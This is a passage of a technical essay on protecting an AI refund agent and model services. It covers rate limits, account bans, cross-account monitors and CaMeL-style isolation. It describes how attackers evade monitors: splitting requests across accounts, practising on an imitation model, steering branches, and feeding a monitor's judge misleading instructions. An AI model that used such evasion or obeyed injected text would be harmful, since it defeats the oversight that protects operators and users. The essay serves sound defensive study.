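QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, ignores packets that fail the check. If it closed the connection instead, anyone who could send junk packets to a connection could cut it off. But ignoring them lets an attacker try many forgeries against one connection. Thomson and Turner's *Using TLS to Secure QUIC*, the final standard, therefore requires each end to count failed packets over the whole life of a connection, even when the key changes, and to close the connection immediately if the total exceeds a limit.

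The limits are set so that the chance of forgery is at most 2^−57, or about one in 144 quadrillion. In the table, v is the number of failed packets, g the number of genuine packets, and l the length of a packet in 16-byte blocks.

| Encryption method | Approximate upper bound on the chance of forgery | Failed packets allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | v × l/2^121 | 2^52 (about 4.5 quadrillion) |
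| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | v/2^93 | 2^36 (about 69 billion) |
| AES-128-CCM | (2l × (v + g))²/2^128 | 2^21.5 (about 3 million) |

For AES-GCM, keeping the bound below 2^−57 limits v to 2^64/l. The largest possible QUIC packet has 2^12 blocks, which gives a limit of 2^52 for a 128-bit key. A 256-bit key would allow far more failures, but Thomson and Turner use the same limit for both because the 128-bit limit is already so large.

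The bound for ChaCha20-Poly1305 doesn't depend on l, so the limit is 2^93 × 2^−57 = 2^36. *Forgery limits on packet protection* (Thomson, 2020) explains this calculation. An attacker who filled a 10-gigabit link with 50-byte packets would reach the limit in about 46 minutes (Thomson estimates five), and the connection would then close.

AES-128-CCM has the lowest limit because its bound grows with the square of v + g, the total number of failed and genuine packets. Keeping the bound below 2^−57 limits v + g to 2^34.5/l, or 2^22.5 for the largest packets. The standard splits that total equally between failed and genuine packets.

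A shorter tag needs a much lower limit. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, 2025), a draft guide to setting such limits, gives an example with a target of 2^−50. AES-128-CCM can tolerate about a billion failures with a 128-bit tag, but only 8,192 with a 64-bit tag.

The shop can use the same method. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most p, and the defender will accept a total chance T that any attempt succeeds, the cap is about T/p attempts. This gives ten guesses for a random four-digit PIN with a T of 0.1%, and 20 tickets for a refund agent with a p of 0.1% and a T of 2%. If the shop wanted a T of one in a million, no cap would be low enough, because a customer's first ticket already carries a thousand times that risk.

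### Accounts times the cap

An attacker can use many connections or accounts. Günther notes that the chance of breaking at least one of many independent keys is no more than the chance of breaking a single key times the number of keys. In QUIC, the total chance of a forgery stays below about one in 137 billion even over a million connections.

A cap on tickets per account doesn't limit the total an attacker can send if the attacker can open more accounts. If the shop caps each account at 20 tickets, one account has a 2% chance of getting an undeserved refund. An attacker with 35 accounts can send 700 tickets and has about an even chance, and one with 500 accounts can send 10,000 and is practically certain to succeed. The attacker's chance depends on the number of accounts times the cap, so if the shop halves the cap, the attacker only needs twice as many accounts.

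Even this assumes that the attacker learns nothing. In the earlier example of a claim with three details, where the replies show which details the agent accepted, 20 tickets gave the attacker a 32% chance. The shop's count starts again at zero with each new account, but the attacker can still use the results from earlier accounts. A second account therefore raises the chance to 78%, and a third to 95%.

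A cap does limit what each account is worth to an attacker. Twenty blind attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of earning $50, bring in $1 on average, so the attack loses money if an account costs more than that to set up. A cap of five tickets lowers the break-even cost to 25 cents. The shop may therefore gain more from making accounts harder to open than from lowering the cap. An account is worth much more to an attacker who already has a ticket that works.

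### What to count

A per-session limit doesn't protect the refund agent, since every ticket is a new session. In a chat, it would cut short a long attempt at persuasion, but the customer could start another.

With a limit per account, an attacker needs a new account for each new allowance, which may take only a new email address. Payment cards are usually harder to get, so a limit per card is stricter, though people can still use several cards or stolen ones. The shop could also limit tickets per order. An attacker would then have to buy something for each new allowance, although they could keep or resell the goods.

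Only a limit on the whole service works no matter how many accounts the attacker has. Suppose the shop normally gets 1,000 tickets a day and pays 100 refunds. An attacker who sends 10,000 tickets in one day would hit any sensible limit on total tickets, but one who spread them over a month would add only about 330 a day. A limit on total refunds would not catch either attack, because 10,000 tickets produce about ten undeserved refunds, which is within the normal variation of a single day. A service-wide limit also lets an attacker use up the day's allowance with junk tickets, so the shop turns away honest customers.

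The shop should count every ticket, not only the refused ones. Login systems count failures because a successful login is good evidence that the person knows the secret, which is also why NIST can recommend resetting the count afterwards. But an approved refund is no evidence that the customer was honest. If the shop counted only refusals, a customer with a working ticket could keep sending it without limit, and if each approval reset the count, every success would allow 20 more attempts. The shop could also set a lower limit on refusals, which honest customers would seldom reach.

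### Bans and replacement accounts

A ban cuts an account's remaining queries to zero, and model suppliers now ban accounts in large numbers. The July update of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year. The January edition reported 1.45 million for the previous half-year. Earlier figures were 690,000, in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.1 million, in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

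An eightfold rise in bans doesn't mean eight times as many attackers. Anthropic has many reasons for banning accounts, including use from countries it doesn't serve, and one organisation may hold thousands of accounts. It's also unclear from the figures how many banned users came back under another name.

Anthropic's reports on distillation come closer to answering that. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, and Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them. TechInformed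 reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when its article appeared.

A larger set of cases followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people linked to Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July. They used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

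Daily use of each account varied widely. The table's last column is a rough average, calculated as if every account were active throughout the period, so some accounts were probably busier than this average.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
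| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

A limit of 20 queries a day per account would have cut Alibaba's and Zhipu's traffic by more than 90%, unless they had found more accounts. It would hardly have affected Xiaomi's or Moonshot's, and it would have restricted the many ordinary Claude users who send more than 20 messages a day. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, though the point about accounts holds whichever company was behind them.

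Anthropic describes a case closer to the shop's problem. One lab ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests to find out which kinds would work. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the lab built a larger campaign on those. A network the size of Moonshot's would have needed two or three requests per account to run the whole trial.

Another company, SenseTime, got part of its data by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't have to send those queries itself. A refund attacker could likewise buy a working ticket from someone else, and the shop would see only a new customer's first ticket.

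Suppliers can respond by making accounts harder to get. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It can now require people to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans those who fail. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

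That helps a lot against distillation, where a company with a tenth of the data gets a much less useful result. It would help the shop less, because a refund attacker needs only one success. If the shop blocked 90% of an attacker's 10,000 tickets, the remaining 1,000 would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one refund. Blocking 99% would lower the chance to about 10%.

### Slower attacks and locked-out customers

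A daily limit doesn't make any single ticket less likely to succeed. At 20 tickets a day per account, an attacker has an even chance of getting a refund after 35 days with one account, or after one day with 35 accounts.

The delay would give staff who review refunds every Friday five chances to notice a 35-day attack, and the shop might change its model in that time. If nobody reads the records and the model stays the same, the delay only postpones the loss.

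Lower caps protect the shop better, but they lock out more honest customers. Suppose the agent approves an honest ticket 90% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. If one refusal blocked further tickets about an order, 10% of honest customers would be locked out. Blocking after three refusals would reduce this to 0.1%, while a liar who sent three tickets would have about a 0.3% chance of approval. That would be a good tradeoff if refusals of honest tickets were independent, but they rarely are. An agent that misunderstands a claim once will often misunderstand the customer's second attempt, so the share of honest customers who reach the limit could be much higher.

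Suppliers also ban some honest users. In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 times and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, up from about 3% in the previous half-year. The reversals amount to less than 0.4% of all bans, but this understates the error rate if many wrongly banned people never appeal.

Attackers can also trigger a lockout deliberately. NIST suggests extra measures to keep someone who is guessing passwords from locking out the account's owner. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces another US government security requirement, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason. A temporary lockout does less harm to the owner, but it also gives the attacker more guesses when it ends. The refund shop can avoid most of this problem by counting only tickets from logged-in customers. If it counted by the email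 address typed into a public form, anyone could use up somebody else's allowance.

When an account reaches the limit, the shop could send any further tickets from it to a member of staff instead of refusing them. The staff member can look at all of them together. An honest customer then waits longer but can still get the money. But the shop needs enough staff, and an attacker with hundreds of accounts can fill their queue.

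### Practice on another copy

All these counters miss queries that never reach the shop. An attacker can rent the same model, write a plausible refund policy and try thousands of stories on this imitation. The shop may then receive only one ticket, already refined by this testing. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can run it at home, where nobody else counts the queries. If the model is available only from its supplier, the supplier can count them, but someone testing refund tickets looks much like a developer building a refund agent.

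Cryptographers face a similar problem. An attacker who has captured some encrypted data can test possible keys on their own computers, without contacting the defender. Günther points out that such offline work raises the chance of success "independent of any usage", so no limit on messages can prevent it. With o offline operations against a k-bit key, the chance is about o/2^k. For 2^80 operations and a 128-bit key, this is 2^−48, and by the draft's estimate, that much computing might cost less than $1 million in 2025. Cryptographers can solve the problem with a longer key, since the same work against 256 bits gives a chance of 2^−176, but the shop has no equivalent of key length to increase.

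Practice on an imitation won't carry over perfectly, because the attacker has to guess the shop's policy and doesn't know what its order records contain. It may still carry over well enough, as CAISI's hijacking attacks did when tried in unfamiliar simulated workplaces. If a ticket that succeeds on the imitation has a 10% chance of succeeding at the real shop, twenty such tickets from a single account would have an 88% chance of producing at least one refund.

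The shop based its cap of 20 on a p of 0.1%, which applies to an unprepared attacker. To get a more realistic figure, the shop can give its testers the same model and a policy written from its public website, let them practise for as long as they like, and then count only the tickets they send to the test copy of the real agent. If p is 10%, even one ticket per account is too many for a 2% target.

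## Link related queries across sessions and accounts

The shop's cap of 20 tickets fails against an attacker with 500 accounts because the software treats each account as a different customer. A monitor can catch such an attacker by linking queries, which means recognising that they belong to the same attack. The monitor runs outside the refund agent and keeps its own record of everyone's tickets, so the agent can stay stateless.

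### How a monitor groups queries

Exact copies of a ticket are easy to find, but attackers usually change the wording. Monitors therefore use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If every vector has length 1, the monitor can measure how similar two texts are by multiplying the numbers in the same positions of their vectors and adding up the results.

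Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a ticket about a missing parcel has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a reworded version has (0.6, 0.8), and a question about shoe sizes has (−0.6, 0.8). The two parcel tickets have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The first ticket and the shoe question have a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

The monitor compares each new query with the average vector of every existing group. The query joins the closest group if the similarity is above a threshold, and otherwise starts a new one. Once a group looks suspicious, a second language model reads some of the group's queries together and classifies them as an attack or not.

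### Detectors for image classifiers

Researchers first developed this kind of memory for image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, but one who sees only the classifier's answers may have to submit thousands of nearly identical pictures to find a change that works. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a detector that looks for such a series by keeping a history for each account and comparing every new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average distance is too small, the operator closes the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

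Both attacks tested still succeeded every time, but the quicker one triggered 288 detections before succeeding and the slower one triggered 6,377. An attacker would have needed a new account after each detection, so the protection depended on how much an account cost.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removed that dependence by keeping one record for all accounts and refusing matching queries instead of banning accounts. It detected most attacks after two to six queries and cut their success rate to 0%. Against the earlier detector, attackers who kept going with new accounts succeeded 78 to 100% of the time.

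In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues raised attack success from almost 0% to almost 100% against four such detectors, including these two. They found that a detector's refusals reveal how it measures similarity, which gives attackers information they can use to evade it. The designers of later detectors claimed that theirs could withstand this attack too, but Ali, Azad and colleagues found in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that attackers could still get past them. Adding random changes to the input pictures lowered attack success by up to 26.5%.

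### A monitor for attacks spread over many accounts

Text is harder to monitor than pictures because attackers can completely reword a request, and because honest people often send similar requests but rarely send similar pictures. The UK AI Security Institute still recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for patterns across traffic, because in its own tests it defeated classifiers that judge one interaction at a time.

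Brown and colleagues built such a monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. An ordinary monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then groups the conversations by similarity and keeps the suspicious ones in each group. It calls a second judge if the latest conversation scores highly or several moderately suspicious ones have accumulated in the group. The judge's instructions treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

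The test used cybersecurity tasks that a weaker model had split among stronger agents in separate accounts. The weaker model solved none of the hard tasks alone and 37 to 40% of them with this help. The test traffic included 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as attack conversations. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
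|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | With linking | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | With linking | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking helped by about ten percentage points in both cases, but it still missed a third of the attacks in the larger stream. A less strict setting caught 85.0% of them and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025, and a newer judge might do better with or without linking.

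Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They found that parts of one attack could end up in several neighbouring groups, which delayed the second judge, and that ambiguous examples stayed in the record too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by checking several related groups for each request and removing duplicates from the record.

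The exercise also showed that linking queries catches ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variations of the same prompt across accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity increased in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens.

Unlike a simple ticket count, the second judge in this kind of monitor reads text that attackers wrote, so they can try to mislead it with instructions or false approvals. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which testers tried this (82%).

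### Stopping repeated attempts

Sabolić and colleagues adapted the same design to a different attack, in which the attacker keeps changing one prompt until a classifier allows it. In their version, the second model judges a group once it contains five queries. If the model finds the group harmful, the monitor refuses every later query assigned to that group.

The experiment used 35 harmful aims and two existing automated attacks. Adding state cut the success rate from 77% to 0% for one attack and from 80% to 9% for the other. With 35 aims, the 0% result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

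The monitor stopped these attacks largely by making its replies useless to the attacker. Once it has blocked a group, the attacker gets the same refusal for every variation, so the replies no longer provide the one bit per query that the search depends on.

Sabolić and colleagues also found that attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time. They note that their results apply to monitors that group queries by similarity, and that monitors using other kinds of links might not have the same weaknesses.

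### Honest users in a blocked group

In the same study, the stateful monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times the stateless classifier's rate of 0.35%.

Suppose that million came with 1,000 attack queries and the monitor caught every one. Only one in 36 blocked queries would then come from an attacker. With a stateless classifier that had a 0.35% false positive rate and also caught every attack, the share would be about one in 4.5, although a real classifier would miss many attacks. In either case, an operator who banned accounts automatically would mostly ban honest people.

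The errors arise because anyone who later asks about something similar is placed in the blocked group and refused too. Raising the similarity threshold makes the groups smaller and spares some of these people, but it also makes parts of an attack more likely to fall into different groups. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off formally for image detectors and derives upper limits on how many attacks a detector can find at a given false positive rate.

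Attackers can also deliberately make a monitor block honest users. Sabolić and colleagues roughly doubled their monitor's false positive rate with 250 queries, about 0.1% of all traffic. A competitor with no interest in refunds might do this to the shop in the week before Christmas.

The shop would probably have a higher false positive rate than a general chatbot because its customers mostly write about the same things, missing and damaged parcels. The 3.5% rate comes from public chat collections on all kinds of subjects, and even at that rate, a shop with 1,000 tickets a day would wrongly block about 35 customers daily. If a storm delayed a lorry, a hundred honest customers might send nearly the same ticket in one afternoon, and a monitor that judged by wording alone could mistake them for an attack.

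As with accounts that reach their limit, the shop could send suspicious groups to staff instead of refusing them. The staff could see that the hundred tickets came from long-standing customers in one delivery area and release them all with one decision. The second model could do some of this too, if the shop gave it the order records along with the tickets.

### Split requests from unknown senders

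The monitors above work best when related queries resemble each other. The parts of a split request may cover different subjects, and the sender may use a new identity for each part.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator knows nothing about who sent a request. It trains an embedding model on thousands of harmful aims and the harmless-looking parts that other models had split them into. The training moves the vectors of parts that serve the same aim closer together, even if the parts share little wording, and moves them away from those of ordinary requests.

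TwinGate blocks a request if its vector is close enough to that of any earlier request. This rule alone would also block many honest people who asked the same question, so a second embedding model, without the special training, first looks for a near-copy among earlier requests. If it finds one, TwinGate repeats the decision it made for that request.

TwinGate blocked at least one part of over 76% of the harmful aims that it had not seen in training, and it refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically already had one or two answers. The first part always gets through, because TwinGate has nothing to compare it with. In a smaller test, requiring two similar earlier requests instead of one lowered the detection rate from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

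In a live test, TwinGate cut an automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%, though attacks adapted to it reached 18%. Its designers tried to make it block honest users and saw no noticeable rise in false positives. Sabolić and colleagues got a different result with their monitor, so vulnerability to this kind of attack may depend on the design.

Four months later, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. It tested monitors on 91 programming tasks that need 365 separate pieces of code, and on 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. Monitors could refuse at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within those limits, TwinGate and a monitor modelled on the one by Brown and colleagues stopped none of the attacks. The best practical monitor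 in the main test still let 97.64% succeed.

The paper proves that better language understanding would not solve this. If three accounts each ask for a different harmless piece of code, they may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the pieces outside the service. The service receives the same requests at the same times in both cases, so any monitor has to treat the two cases alike.

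The cost of stopping such an attack is easy to work out. If ten people ask for the same piece and nothing distinguishes the attacker from the other nine, a monitor that wants a 50% chance of refusing the attacker has to refuse half of the others on average. For attackers who get one attempt, the lowest success rate that any monitor can guarantee is

1 − B/D,

where B is the average number of honest requests it refuses and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. In the simplest version of the test, each of the 365 pieces had one honest request. A monitor needs to withhold only one piece per task, so D was 91. It would still have to refuse a quarter of all honest requests to stop every attack.

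If honest users keep their accounts and attackers arrive with new ones, a monitor that tracks identity can be stricter with new accounts and refuse far fewer honest requests. An ideal monitor could then stop every one-attempt attack by refusing only about 0.8% of honest requests. The advantage shrinks when attackers can try again. If the monitor may refuse at most 1% of honest requests, the attack success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with 16.

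The two papers differ mainly on how often honest people ask for exactly the pieces an attacker needs. The harmless traffic in the TwinGate test was a broad mixture, while the later test paired every attack request with at least ten honest equivalents. Neither paper measured how often honest people make such requests in a real service. TwinGate's results are the better guide for services where they are rare, and the proof applies where they are common.

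In the refund shop the overlap is nearly complete, because liars and honest customers tell the same story. But the shop has better evidence than wording. The four $50 claims from earlier all concern one order, so the order number links them. A refund also has to go somewhere, whereas an attacker can copy answers and combine them in private. If 30 accounts ask for refunds on the same payment card, the shop can link them even if their messages are worded differently. An attacker would need 30 cards to avoid this. Sun and colleagues also suggest reliable identity checks and costs for new identities as ways around their result.

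### Evidence from real services

Companies do link accounts, as Anthropic did to uncover the distillation campaigns it reported in February. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise such traffic. One reseller network mixed its distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder, so blocking a whole network may also cut off customers who had no part in the attack.

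These cases show that linking can work at a very large scale, but not how much it misses, because nobody can count the campaigns Anthropic didn't find.

The published detection rates come from simulated traffic. Brown and colleagues used at most 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and report that the advantage of linking narrows as harmless traffic grows. A large provider may receive thousands or millions of harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at 100 to one, a system with a false positive rate of 1.47% refuses about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the 272 harmful conversations in the same stream.

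Sabolić and colleagues measured attack success without any harmless traffic in the stream. Grouping an attacker's queries may be harder when they arrive among thousands of others on similar subjects. They built their monitors from general-purpose models with written instructions, whereas some AI developers train classifiers for this task. They did not measure the cost of running their monitor.

An operator such as the shop can fill some of these gaps by running a monitor for a few weeks without blocking anything, and recording what it would have blocked. Staff could check a sample of those records to estimate the false positive rate for the shop's own customers. To estimate the detection rate, the shop would have to add its own test attacks, because it doesn't know which real tickets were dishonest.

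### Delay, storage and privacy

A monitor that waits for five similar queries can't detect a pattern in the first four. If each ticket has a 0.1% chance of success, those four give an attacker only a 0.4% chance of a refund. If the attacker has practised on an imitation of the system and each ticket has a 10% chance, the four tickets give a 34% chance. Linking therefore helps most against attackers who learn on the live system. It can't detect practice elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged for their image detector.

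When an agent takes many actions, an attacker can do a lot of harm before being detected. In the slowest cases that Brown and colleagues measured, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37 under the ordinary monitor. Processing time is less of a problem, because their monitor sent only about 1% of requests to the second judge and added very little to the response time for the rest.

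Storage limits how far back a monitor can look. Ali and colleagues cite an estimate of about 95 gigabytes for a million users with 100 queries each, or roughly one kilobyte per query. The refund shop could keep a year of tickets in less than half a gigabyte. Storage is a bigger constraint for a large provider, especially if it keeps the vectors in fast memory. TwinGate can hold about six million requests on a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, which covers 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second.

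A patient attacker can wait until the monitor has deleted its record of earlier queries. If the shop emptied its record every night, someone who sent four tickets a day would never form a group of five. At a 0.1% chance per ticket, they would have an even chance of a refund after about 170 days. TwinGate reduces this problem by merging similar old requests into one vector. Detection stayed close to its full level when the number of stored vectors was 25% of the number of requests, but fell noticeably at 15%. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) proposes a fixed-size memory that keeps only the most suspicious fragments from each session.

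Storing less also protects privacy. A stateless agent can discard a customer's message after replying, but a monitor has to keep some trace of it to compare with other people's messages. The image detectors could store compact codes instead of pictures, and Blacklight used one-way hashes, which are very hard to reverse. These hashes can match nearly identical queries, but they don't preserve meaning well enough to match a reworded ticket. A vector that preserves meaning also retains some information about the customer. The monitor by Brown and colleagues goes further and stores excerpts of suspicious conversations, which its second judge reads alongside other people's.

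Some customers won't accept this, as Anthropic found when businesses objected to its 30-day retention rule. The shop could reasonably compromise by linking tickets mainly by order, payment card, amount and date, which it has to keep for its accounts anyway. It could let staff read the original tickets only when a group looks suspicious, and store the vectors separately for a few weeks. An attacker who waited longer than that between tickets would avoid the comparison of wording, but a reused card would still link the tickets.

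## Restrict what a successful attack can do

A monitor misses some attacks, so the shop should also limit what the refund agent can do after someone has fooled it. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because the model may ignore limits that appear only in its instructions.

### Actions that the software never permits

Suppose the harness has no function for emailing the shop's customer list. A ticket might convince the model to send the list to a stranger, but the model would have no way to do it. The success rate per attempt is then exactly 0, and so is the chance of at least one success in q attempts:

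1 − (1 − 0)^q = 0.

The attack stays impossible after a billion tickets, even though the agent remembers none of them, and even if the model is hostile. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that even a deliberately corrupted model cannot send a secret through a network path that the operating system does not provide.

All this depends on the software being correct. Security engineers call a program that checks every action a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the three classic requirements: the agent cannot act without going through the monitor, nobody can tamper with the monitor, and the monitor is small enough for people to verify. A language model that screens actions is too large to meet the last requirement.

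*APort Vault* (2026) tested a payment policy enforced by software outside the model. At the strictest level, the software refused all 9,385 transfer requests, although the models often tried again after a refusal. At three looser levels, it allowed 25,453 of 25,640 requests, so the protection depends on what the policy permits. The test included no legitimate payments, so the strictest policy may have been too strict to use.

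### How CaMeL works

The simplest restriction is to give an agent only the tools it needs. But an email assistant needs to both read and send messages, and instructions hidden in a message it reads could make it send another. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this problem by separating the user's instructions from the data the agent reads.

Suppose the shop's manager asks a CaMeL assistant to email the accountant a summary of this week's tickets. Based on the description in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the assistant would work as follows.

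1. A "privileged" language model reads the manager's request and a description of the available tools. It does not see any tickets.
2. The privileged model writes a short Python program that fetches the tickets, gets a summary of them and emails it to the accountant.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the tickets in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
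4. A second, "quarantined" model reads the tickets and writes the summary. It has no tools.
5. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the restrictions on the tickets.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the inputs and their origins against a security policy. The policy could, for example, forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

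The program exists before any model reads a ticket, so hidden text cannot add a new step to it, such as emailing a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Hidden text can still make the summary wrong and, if the program contains an "if", influence which branch runs.

CaMeL is designed for a trusted user, but the refund agent's attacker is the user. To use it, the shop would have to treat its own policy as the instruction and every ticket as data. The program would then always read the ticket, have the quarantined model check whether the claim meets the policy, and pay or refuse. A ticket could not make the agent do anything else, but an attacker could still lie in the ticket to make the program take the "pay" branch, which it must contain for honest customers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering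 and shows that it works against a version of CaMeL that operates a computer through its screen.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

The main test of CaMeL uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has hidden instructions in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its guarantee succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives 67% instead of 77%, possibly because it draws on a different version of the CaMeL paper.

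Later tests mostly confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when it was not under attack. On a set of new cases, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, with a task completion rate of 27.5%. PromptArmor, a language model that looks for injections and removes them, let through 7.5% of the attacks but kept task completion at 90%. However, it offers no guarantee, and an attacker who adapts to it may succeed more often.

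Some of CaMeL's measured security comes from tasks that it never finishes. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 cases in which the attack failed but CaMeL did not complete the user's task either, and in 4,706 of them the agent made at most two tool calls. The model in that test often failed to write a complete program, so a better model should help. Peters-Gill and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested teams of agents, each protected by CaMeL, on tasks involving industrial equipment. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

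Even a better model can't plan for everything. For example, a checkout page may tell a shopper to log in first, and the program may have no step for that. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require changing the plan along the way, and they wrote 60 new tasks that all do. CaMeL completed none of the new tasks with any of four older models, and none of the attacks succeeded.

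A planner can prepare for more situations by writing more branches. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer. Their programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of their normal performance. But an attacker may be able to steer the agent into each extra branch. The refund agent would lose much less performance because it follows the same few steps for every ticket.

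### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's interpreter has to track every influence on a value, including indirect ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it can miss an influence when untrusted data determines which branch runs, and then wrongly treat the result as trusted. They also report that CaMeL can leak information when it retries failed programs, because the pattern of failures over repeated attempts can reveal it, much as padding oracles did.

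The guarantee also does not automatically extend to a team of agents. If one agent includes a customer's text in its message to another, the second agent treats that text as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels.

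*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from a CaMeL-style check on agents that run shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system). The researchers built a simplified version of the check, so the result may not apply to CaMeL itself. Still, it suggests that limiting an agent's tools achieves little when one of them can do almost anything.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several related designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

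| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get it to pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about one document |
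| Dual model | One model has tools but cannot read the data; the other reads the data but has no tools | Corrupt the data that the first model passes on |
| Code, then execute | The model first writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

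For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector or context minimisation. They also recommend a login check, so that nobody can return another customer's order. The refund agent would become an action selector if its model output only "approve" or "refuse", as it would to make refusals uniform. This would restrict its actions about as well as CaMeL would, without needing a model to write a new program for every ticket. Neither design can detect a customer's false claims.

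### Permissions enforced by an operating system

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) enforces permissions at a lower level. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, with only about 10,000 lines of code. Machine-checked proofs show that, in certain configurations, the code meets its specification. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment. An agent can call a function only if it holds an unforgeable permission to do so, and the designer fixes these permissions before the system starts.

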